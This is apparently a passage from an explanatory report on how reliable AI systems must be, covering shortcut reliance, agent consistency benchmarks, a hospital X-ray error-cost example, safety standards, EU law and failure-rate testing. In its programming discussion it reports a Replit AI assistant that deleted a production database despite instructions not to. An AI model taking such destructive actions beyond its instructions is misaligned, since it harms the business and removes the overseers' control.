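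A test on data from a different source may still miss a model's reliance on shortcuts, because the new data can contain the same shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked popular question-answering models by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, and compared this ranking with the models' order on various test sets. The correlation between the rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.70 for an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data. It was only 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the five test sets from other sources, so those two were worse guides to robustness than the ordinary test.

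Štefánik and colleagues measured how much a model relies on a shortcut by splitting the test questions into those where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it doesn't, then comparing the model's accuracy on each part. The vendor can do the same with the scanner mark if it can find some images where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

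A test set from another hospital may still contain nothing very unusual. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a weather network called FourCastNet forecasts strong storms when such storms are removed from its training data. The researchers trained several versions on global records from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another excluded every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale. Two more excluded these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then used each version to forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

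All the versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather as a whole. But the version trained on weaker storms, with no strong cyclones from any region, couldn't forecast a category 5 storm. It detected that a storm was developing but consistently underestimated its strength, an error that would leave people without a warning.

The versions trained without strong storms from a single ocean basin did better. They showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, which suggests that they could use what they had learned from strong storms in other basins. This surprised the researchers, because a network could have inferred a storm's region from the inputs and learned separate rules for each region.

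The experiment covered one network and one type of extreme weather, though Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to behave similarly because they learn in similar ways. The design is unusually informative because the researchers knew exactly what the network had never seen. The vendor could copy it by training the network once without the largest collapses from any hospital, and again without those from just one hospital. If the network misses the largest collapses at that hospital after the first training run but finds them after the second, a hospital with few severe cases can probably rely on examples from elsewhere, provided someone supplies them.

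### Repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools

A language-model agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. For an agent, new data can mean the same request worded differently. An agent may even fail on exactly the same request it handled correctly a minute earlier.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, work with files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from the τ-bench benchmark, in which the agent serves simulated airline customers. They excluded the other 24 τ-bench tasks because those contained errors.

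Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. An agent that succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of $(2p-1)^2$ for that task. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because outcome consistency measures how predictable the result is to a user.

The researchers also had a language model reword each task in five ways, changed the formats that the tools used, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. For each change, they divided the agent's accuracy under that change by its normal accuracy and capped the ratio at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but their scores varied much more when tasks were reworded. Consistency was low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which averages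 scores for consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to judge their own success, rose moderately on τ-bench over two years of releases and hardly at all on GAIA.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public dashboard for these tests, also covers 15 agents and adds no newer generation of models, but readers can use it to compare individual models. The table compares two OpenAI models on τ-bench, using results from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

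| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The failure rate almost halved, from 39.7% to 20.5%, and the effect of rewording disappeared. The small rise in consistency could easily be due to chance, because there were only 26 tasks.

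Failures can fall quickly while reliability rises slowly. In the GAIA results listed in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, one agent with an accuracy of 79.2% has a reliability score of 0.84, and another with an accuracy of 25.7% scores 0.82. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, an earlier account of the work, that they designed the measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the model to its tools on each, so an agent in another job may behave differently.

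*Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and much easier questions. It gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

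These percentages overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The drop in accuracy from a single try to consistent success is better evidence because it shows that the models often had the ability a question required but did not always use it.

### Whether larger networks close the gap

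Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well within their training distribution and tend to fail outside it, and that making them larger won't fix this. His paper *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) describes small networks that learned to copy binary numbers. All the training numbers were even, so their last digit was always 0. Given an odd number, the networks typically changed its final 1 to a 0. This happens because the training method changes each parameter in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a parameter attached to an input that is always 0 never changes.

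FourCastNet is much larger than those networks, and its failure with category 5 storms looks rather similar. Marcus found further support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The models solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, when it had few discs, but their accuracy collapsed when it had more. However, a puzzle with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Critics replied that the longest answers exceeded the length the models could write, and that some puzzles of another type in the test had no solution. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about generalisation.

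Researchers also disagree about what large models' successes show. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that large models' apparent success on new kinds of image often came from similar images in their training data. A test set of sketches or paintings may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

The proofs of 2026 are harder to explain in that way. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge's formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that confirmed this proof, which Alpöge found with the AI model Claude. No training set contained these results, because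 nobody had found them yet. So Marcus's claim is wrong if it means that networks can only return answers close to ones they have seen.

The proofs don't show that a network will be right on every unfamiliar case. A new proof may combine familiar kinds of steps, and nobody can tell whether it lies outside the training distribution of a model trained on most of mathematics. Mathematicians can also discard any number of failed attempts, because a computer can check a finished proof step by step. A radiologist who relies on the network gets one answer per X-ray and no such check. The top five models in the DeepMind test showed a similar difference between occasional and consistent success. They succeeded at least once in four tries in every family of questions, but were consistently right in 85.8% of the families.

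For ordinary shifts, Miller and colleagues' line gives a more exact estimate of what better networks can achieve. The table uses an invented line with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$.

| Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data | Errors on new data compared with old |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 87.4% | 2.5 times as many |
| 99% | 96.6% | 3.4 times as many |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.8 times as many |

As networks improve, the gap between accuracy on the old test set and on new data shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 0.4, and errors on the new data become rare. But the old test set understates the number of errors by a growing factor. If a use can tolerate one error in 1,000, a network that met that target on the vendor's data would make nearly five errors in 1,000 on new data.

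Rabanser and colleagues think that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't believe a straight-line projection, though they acknowledge that one drawn through their reliability scores would reach 100% within three years. Their data can't yet show which projection is right, and models have improved quickly since the first ones they tested.

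Larger training collections help in one way that is consistent with Marcus's argument. Once developers add strong cyclones, or X-rays from scanners without a mark, those cases are no longer outside the training distribution. This probably removes many failures, and it removes the common ones first, because a larger collection is most likely to include the conditions that occur most often. If the vendor claims that a larger network has closed the gap, the hospital can ask it to run the old and new networks on data from the same held-out hospitals and report the collapses each network missed at each hospital.

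## Deciding how many errors a use can tolerate

The hospital can expect about 500 missed collapses and 4,750 false alarms a year in its emergency department. Error rates like these would be very good for a shopping site, but no regulator would accept them in an aircraft's flight controls. The hospital has to work out where reading X-rays falls between those two uses.

The hospital first has to say what counts as an error. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. The hospital might decide, for example, that overlooking a tiny collapse that needs no treatment does not count as an error.

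### Eight questions about a use

The table gives eight questions with a rough score for each answer. Higher scores leave less room for error.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst single error? | Inconvenience | Injury or loss that people recover from | Death or ruin |
| How many decisions does the network make a year? | Under 1,000 | Up to a million | Over a million |
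| Can anyone undo the error? | Easily | At a cost | No |
| Does anyone notice it before it does harm? | Nearly always | Sometimes | Rarely |
| What does a check cost, compared with doing the work by hand? | Very little | Perhaps half as much | As much, or there is no time to check |
| Do errors strike many cases at once? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Who bears the harm? | The user who chose the network | That user's clients or customers | People who had no say |
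| How often do people or existing systems make such errors? | Often | Occasionally | Very rarely |

A total score would be misleading, because a low score on one question can't make up for an error that kills someone. If the worst error scores 2 and people can't notice it in time or undo it, the use needs a separate limit on that error.

The number of decisions matters because rare errors add up. If a service makes a billion recommendations a day and one in a million is wrong, it will make about 1,000 errors a day. It is also a mistake to infer an error rate from a list of incidents alone. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents is not very informative without a record of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked.

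The cost of checking can matter more than the error rate. Suppose that a piece of work costs $m$ to do by hand and $c$ to check, and that a checker who finds an error in the network's version does the work again by hand. If the network errs on a share $e$ of the work and the checker catches every error, the average cost is $c + em$. Using the network is cheaper whenever

$$e < 1 - \frac{c}{m}$$

If a memo takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, it is worth delegating to a network even if the network gets almost 90% of its memos wrong. When a computer can check proofs, checking takes almost no time, so almost any failure rate will do. But to check a network's answer about an X-ray, a radiologist has to read the X-ray, which is the whole job. The network therefore saves no time if radiologists check every answer, and if they skip some images, errors on those images can reach patients.

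People also miss errors they are supposed to catch. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that in a well-designed plant an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in 10, and at best one time in 100. People may miss a larger share of errors when the network is more accurate. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox", in which more accurate language models encourage uncritical reliance and weaken the checks on them. For example, if a network errs on 5% of cases and its users catch 90% of the errors, 0.5% of cases go wrong. If an improved version errs on 2% of cases but its users catch only 70% of the errors, 0.6% of cases go wrong.

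Errors that affect many cases at once weaken another common safeguard, a second opinion. If two readers each miss 10% of collapses independently, both miss the same one 1% of the time, whereas two copies of one network with the same miss rate both miss it 10% of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates gave the wrong joint failure rate.

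### The yearly cost of the X-ray network's errors

Suppose that a missed collapse costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1. The yearly loss is then

$$500 \times 100 + 4{,}750 \times 1 = 54{,}750$$

Misses account for 91% of this, even though there are far fewer of them. The hospital can reduce them without a better network by lowering the threshold. The network scores each image and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold, so a lower threshold finds more collapses but also raises more false alarms. The table assumes that the scores in each group of patients follow a bell curve, with equal spreads and averages that fit the 90% and 5% in the example.

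| False-alarm rate | Collapses found | Missed collapses | False alarms | Yearly loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 72.6% | 1,371 | 950 | 138,050 |
| 5% | 90.0% | 500 | 4,750 | 54,750 |
| 10% | 95.0% | 250 | 9,500 | 34,500 |
| 20% | 98.1% | 93 | 19,000 | 28,300 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 9 | 47,500 | 48,400 |

The lowest possible loss is about 28,200, at a false-alarm rate of 18.5%. The threshold that gives this rate flags every image with at least a 1% chance of showing a collapse (1/101, because a miss is now 100 times as bad as a false alarm; it was 1/21 when a miss was 20 times as bad). The vendor's setting flags only images with a chance of about 8% or more, which would be right if a miss were about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. By choosing a threshold, the vendor has therefore also chosen how much worse to treat a miss than a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

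The best threshold depends on where the hospital uses the network. The vendor's threshold is badly wrong for the emergency department but nearly right for routine check-ups, where 1% of images show a collapse. At check-ups it gives a yearly loss of 14,950, and the best possible threshold would only reduce this to about 14,300.

The loss assigned to each error is also uncertain. If a miss counts as only 20 units, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% barely changes the emergency department's total loss, from 14,750 to 14,500, while raising it to 20% increases the loss to 20,860. The loss per false alarm may also rise with the number of alarms. Going from 10% to 20% finds 157 more collapses, which saves 15,700 units at the original 100 units per miss, but adds 9,500 false alarms. If these delay other patients' results enough to count as 2 units each, they add 19,000 units, and the hospital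 does better to stay at 10%. Real networks probably do worse than the last rows of the table in any case, because some collapses leave little trace on an X-ray.

The network's loss also has to be compared with the loss without it. Suppose that the hospital's radiologists, working alone, miss 8% of collapses and raise false alarms on 2% of the other images. Their yearly loss is 41,900. The network's loss is higher than theirs at the vendor's setting but lower at a 10% false-alarm rate.

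### Why an average can hide a disaster

Suppose that a rival vendor offers a network whose ordinary errors cost 50,000 units a year. Each year, however, there is a 0.5% chance that a hidden fault makes it miss every collapse all year, at a cost of 500,000. Its expected yearly loss is

$$0.995 \times 50{,}000 + 0.005 \times 500{,}000 = 52{,}250$$

This is less than 54,750, so going by the average, the hospital should switch to the rival. But if the chance of the fault is really 2% a year, the expected loss is 59,000 and the hospital should not switch. Even ten years of use would hardly help it tell which chance is right, because the probability of seeing no fault in that time is 95% at the lower chance and 82% at 2%.

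Even if the hospital knew the number, going by the average would mean accepting 5,000 missed collapses in one year in exchange for slightly smaller losses in the other 199. Few hospitals would agree to that, and many would not survive that year to benefit from the smaller losses.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Their separate safety score can also hide severe failures if it is read alone. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits high-severity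 violations in 1%. A buyer who is worried about deleted databases therefore needs to know the rate of high-severity violations.

### Seven uses compared

The table scores seven uses on the eight questions, with programming split in two. The scores are judgements, and organising the work differently could change them.

| Use | Worst error | Number of decisions | Undoing | Noticing | Checking | Many at once | Who bears it | Existing errors |
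|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product recommendation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather forecasting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Programming, with tests and review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Programming, by an agent that can delete live data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal filings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Radiology | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
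| Driving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flight control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Product recommendation tolerates a very high error rate. If customers ignore 95 of every 100 suggestions, the shop still profits from the other five, and it only needs to track average performance.

Everyday weather forecasts can tolerate more error than storm warnings can. People are used to temperature forecasts that are a degree or two out, and forecasters issue new ones within hours. But underestimating a category 5 cyclone, as the neural network FourCastNet did when trained on data without strong storms, can leave a coast unprepared. A weather service could reasonably use such a network for everyday forecasts years before relying on it alone for storm warnings.

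In programming, how many errors are tolerable depends mostly on what the network is allowed to change. A faulty suggestion that fails a test wastes a few minutes, but Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to. A model that is acceptable for suggesting code to be tested could be reckless to use with access to live data, so we can't usefully judge whether it is accurate enough for programming in general.

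A lawyer can tolerate a high error rate in a model's draft of a legal filing, because looking up a cited case takes minutes. The version that goes to court can contain almost no errors, because lawyers very rarely invent a case themselves, and a court that finds a fabricated citation may doubt the rest of the document. Legal filings have turned out to be riskier than they look because some lawyers file the draft without checking it.

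Driving is a demanding use even if a network only has to match ordinary drivers. People in the United States drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so the network could make a fatal error only about that often, while making an enormous number of small decisions that nobody can check in time. Flight control has the same difficulties, and one fault can kill hundreds of passengers or affect every aircraft with the same software.

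### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Engineers who design protective systems have set numerical targets for decades. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, with one scale for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that act often or all the time.

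| Level | Failures when a rarely needed system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous operation |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

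The required level follows from the risk. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will accept at most one explosion every 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in the 5,000 times it is needed, which calls for level 3.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the first edition of the standard, also limits how low a failure rate anyone may claim for a single system. The limit is one failure per 100,000 times the system has to act, or a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of continuous operation. An owner who needs a lower failure rate has to add a different kind of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve. Under the standard, each industry decides which level of safety a particular application needs.

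The X-ray network falls far outside this range. Collapses occur many times a day, so the hourly scale applies, and 500 misses a year is one every 17.5 hours. Level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The comparison is loose because the standard covers equipment control, not diagnosis, but it shows that a medical network can be useful while failing far more often than engineers would accept in a safety device.

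The IEC is revising the standard to deal with AI. A draft of the third edition from BSI, Britain's standards body, divides AI software into classes. It covers class I directly, and class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Aviation has the best-known target for failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated the rules for assessing aircraft systems, and the accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, bases how often a failure may happen on how severe it is.

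| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

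The acceptable rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. In terms of expected loss, this amounts to treating each class as 100 times as bad as the one before.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion target comes from. Aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a typical large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each failure condition, while the target for the whole aircraft is one accident in 10 million hours. By comparison, at an average of 30 miles an hour, US drivers travel for a little under 3 million hours per road death.

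Even if a system meets the number, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. It counts multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so failures in two copies of one network would probably count as one. The FAA also says that calculated probabilities should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. For software too complex to test exhaustively, it relies on a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when the possible consequences are worse. A network in charge of flight controls therefore needs an independent backup as well as a very low error rate.

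### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup.

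These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Those laws cover medical devices, so the later date will probably apply to the X-ray network. If the vendor puts it on the market before then, the duties will apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

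The same regulation moves machinery to its own safety law, which must offer a similar level of protection. It also requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's requirements into account, and allows the Commission to limit some duties where other product laws already protect people equally well.

It is reasonable for a law that covers both hiring software and medical scanners to set no number, but this leaves much undecided. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard the provisions will be to put into practice, and aims to help those writing the standards. Li and colleagues think that EU law relies too heavily on accuracy and so overlooks harms such as misplaced trust. The duty to declare accuracy is the most useful part for the hospital, provided that the vendor declares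 the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The hospital can then use both in its own calculation, but it will have to decide for itself whether 54,750 is too much.

### Rival standards of acceptability

One popular standard is that a network should be better than the people it replaces. If it is, every year of delay leads to deaths that the network would have prevented. Waymo appeals to this standard when it compares its driverless cars' crash record with human drivers'.

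Requiring a network to do better than people leaves open which people it should be compared with and who should benefit. A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver but worse than a sober, attentive one, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A network may also harm different people from those harmed by human errors. Suppose it misses 300 collapsed lungs where radiologists missed 400, but the radiologists would have found 250 of those 300. Fewer patients are harmed overall, but 250 are worse off because of the network, and they had no say in the decision to use it.

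English law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Courts have read this to mean that an organisation must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A system that outperformed the radiologists would still fall short if a cheap change could prevent more misses. According to Ladkin (2008), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets this requirement.

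This standard can require more than minimising the expected loss. If each extra false alarm counts as 2 units of loss, moving from a 10% to a 20% false-alarm rate adds 19,000 units and prevents 15,700, so a hospital that only minimised expected loss would stay at 10%. But 19,000 is only about 1.2 times 15,700, which is hardly grossly disproportionate. A hospital under this duty might therefore have to make the change or hire another radiologist. The standard's weakness is that "grossly" has no fixed value, so two careful people can disagree about it.

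A third view is that some errors are never acceptable. This suits errors that ordinary software or a simple rule can prevent. A company can ensure that an agent never deletes its live data by withholding permission to delete anything. It can't get the same assurance from the network's own judgement, as Replit's customer discovered. A hospital that tolerated no missed collapses would have to flag every image, which would make the network useless.

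Even bans tend to allow for some errors. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. But if a system isn't intended for that purpose, its provider can comply by taking reasonable and adequate safety measures. Under the regulation's preamble, measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images are acceptable.

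Surveys suggest that many people want AI to make fewer errors than people do. Lenskjold and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked staff in a Danish radiology department what error rate they would accept. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In experiments by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), many people thought they drove more safely than average, so a car that was only safer than average didn't seem good enough for them.

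These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may become more tolerant after using a system for a while, or less tolerant after a well-publicised accident. Some extra strictness is also reasonable, because one network can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, which no radiologist can do, and because its error rate on new patients is usually less certain than that of the staff.

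The hospital in the example could reasonably let the network miss up to 5% of collapses and raise false alarms on up to 10% of other images. At those rates, the yearly loss is 34,500, compared with 41,900 for its radiologists. Because an average might hide worse results for some patients, the hospital could also require the network to miss no more than 8% of collapses in any large group of patients, since that is the radiologists' rate. If it later has more radiologists to answer alarms, it should lower the threshold to find more of the collapses the network still misses.

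## Showing before release that errors are rare enough

The hospital has decided to tolerate missing at most 5% of collapses, and the network it was offered misses 10%. Suppose the vendor offers a new version and says it misses at most 1%. The hospital wants evidence for that claim before any patient depends on the new version.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the new version's true miss rate, and suppose the hospital tries it on $n$ confirmed collapses, each an independent draw from its own patients. The chance of seeing no miss is $(1-p)^n$. If there is no miss, the hospital can reject every value of $p$ that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

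$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so after $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. To support the vendor's figure of 1%, the hospital needs about 300 confirmed collapses with no misses. To support its own limit of 5%, it needs only about 60. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

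In the emergency department, where 5% of images show a collapse, finding 300 collapses takes about 6,000 images, or three weeks of images at 100,000 a year. At routine check-ups, where 1% of images show one, it takes about 30,000. Radiologists have to check all of these images, because checking only the ones the network flagged would hide every collapse it missed. The hospital could save time by using known collapses from its archive, but those are the ones somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to spot.

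The trials also have to be independent. Three X-rays from each of 100 patients provide much less evidence than one X-ray from each of 300 patients, because a network that misses a collapse once will probably miss it again in the same patient's next X-ray.

The 95% means that a network with a miss rate above 1% would pass the test less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular network's miss rate is below 1%. If the vendor tries 20 versions on the same cases and submits one that missed nothing, the chance that such a network passes can exceed 5%. Limiting the chance for each version to 0.25% (5% divided by 20) keeps the overall chance within 5%, but doubles the number of cases needed to about 600.

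If the network misses some cases, the limit is higher. With $k$ misses, it is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would be only 5% likely:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-np}\,\frac{(np)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Misses seen | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Confirmed collapses needed to show 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 |
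| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700 |

A small test that allows no misses rejects many good networks. A network with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the rate the vendor claims, passes such a test of 300 cases only 22% of the time. If the hospital uses 1,700 cases and allows 10 misses, the same network passes about three times in four, while a network that misses 1% passes one time in 20. The hospital has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, a network that misses 1% will pass more than 5% of the time. If the vendor repairs the network after a miss, the count starts again because the repaired network is a new one.

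### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

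That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths and requires the cars only to match human drivers. If the cars are really 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement, which would take those hundred cars about 500 years. If they are only 5% safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it changes from year to year.

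Less serious events are much easier to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough to show the same for crashes. By counting events before release, a developer can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary crashes but almost nothing about deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in, though they expect some uncertainty to remain.

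### Why testing cannot establish the rates required in flight

The target for an aircraft fault that could kill everyone on board is one failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about ordinary software at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and one failure is still far too few to estimate the failure rate well.

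Butler and Finelli then considered two ways round the problem. In one, engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six real programs. For one program, the trend reached the required rate only after 23 bugs had been fixed, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing.

The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs, the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. Independence is just as hard to test as the original claim. For example, each version might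 fail once in 100,000 hours and two versions might fail together once in 10 million, hundreds of times as often as independence would imply. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

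Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, a little over a year of testing could show that it meets the required rate. The X-ray network is a bit like this, since it could process a year's images in hours. This speed doesn't help much, because the hospital also needs to know which images show a collapse.

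The argument applies to a neural network as much as to any other program. It shows that nobody can establish such low failure rates by running the system and counting failures, not that such rates are impossible. A vendor who quotes one for a flight-control network must therefore be relying on something else.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance.

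| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

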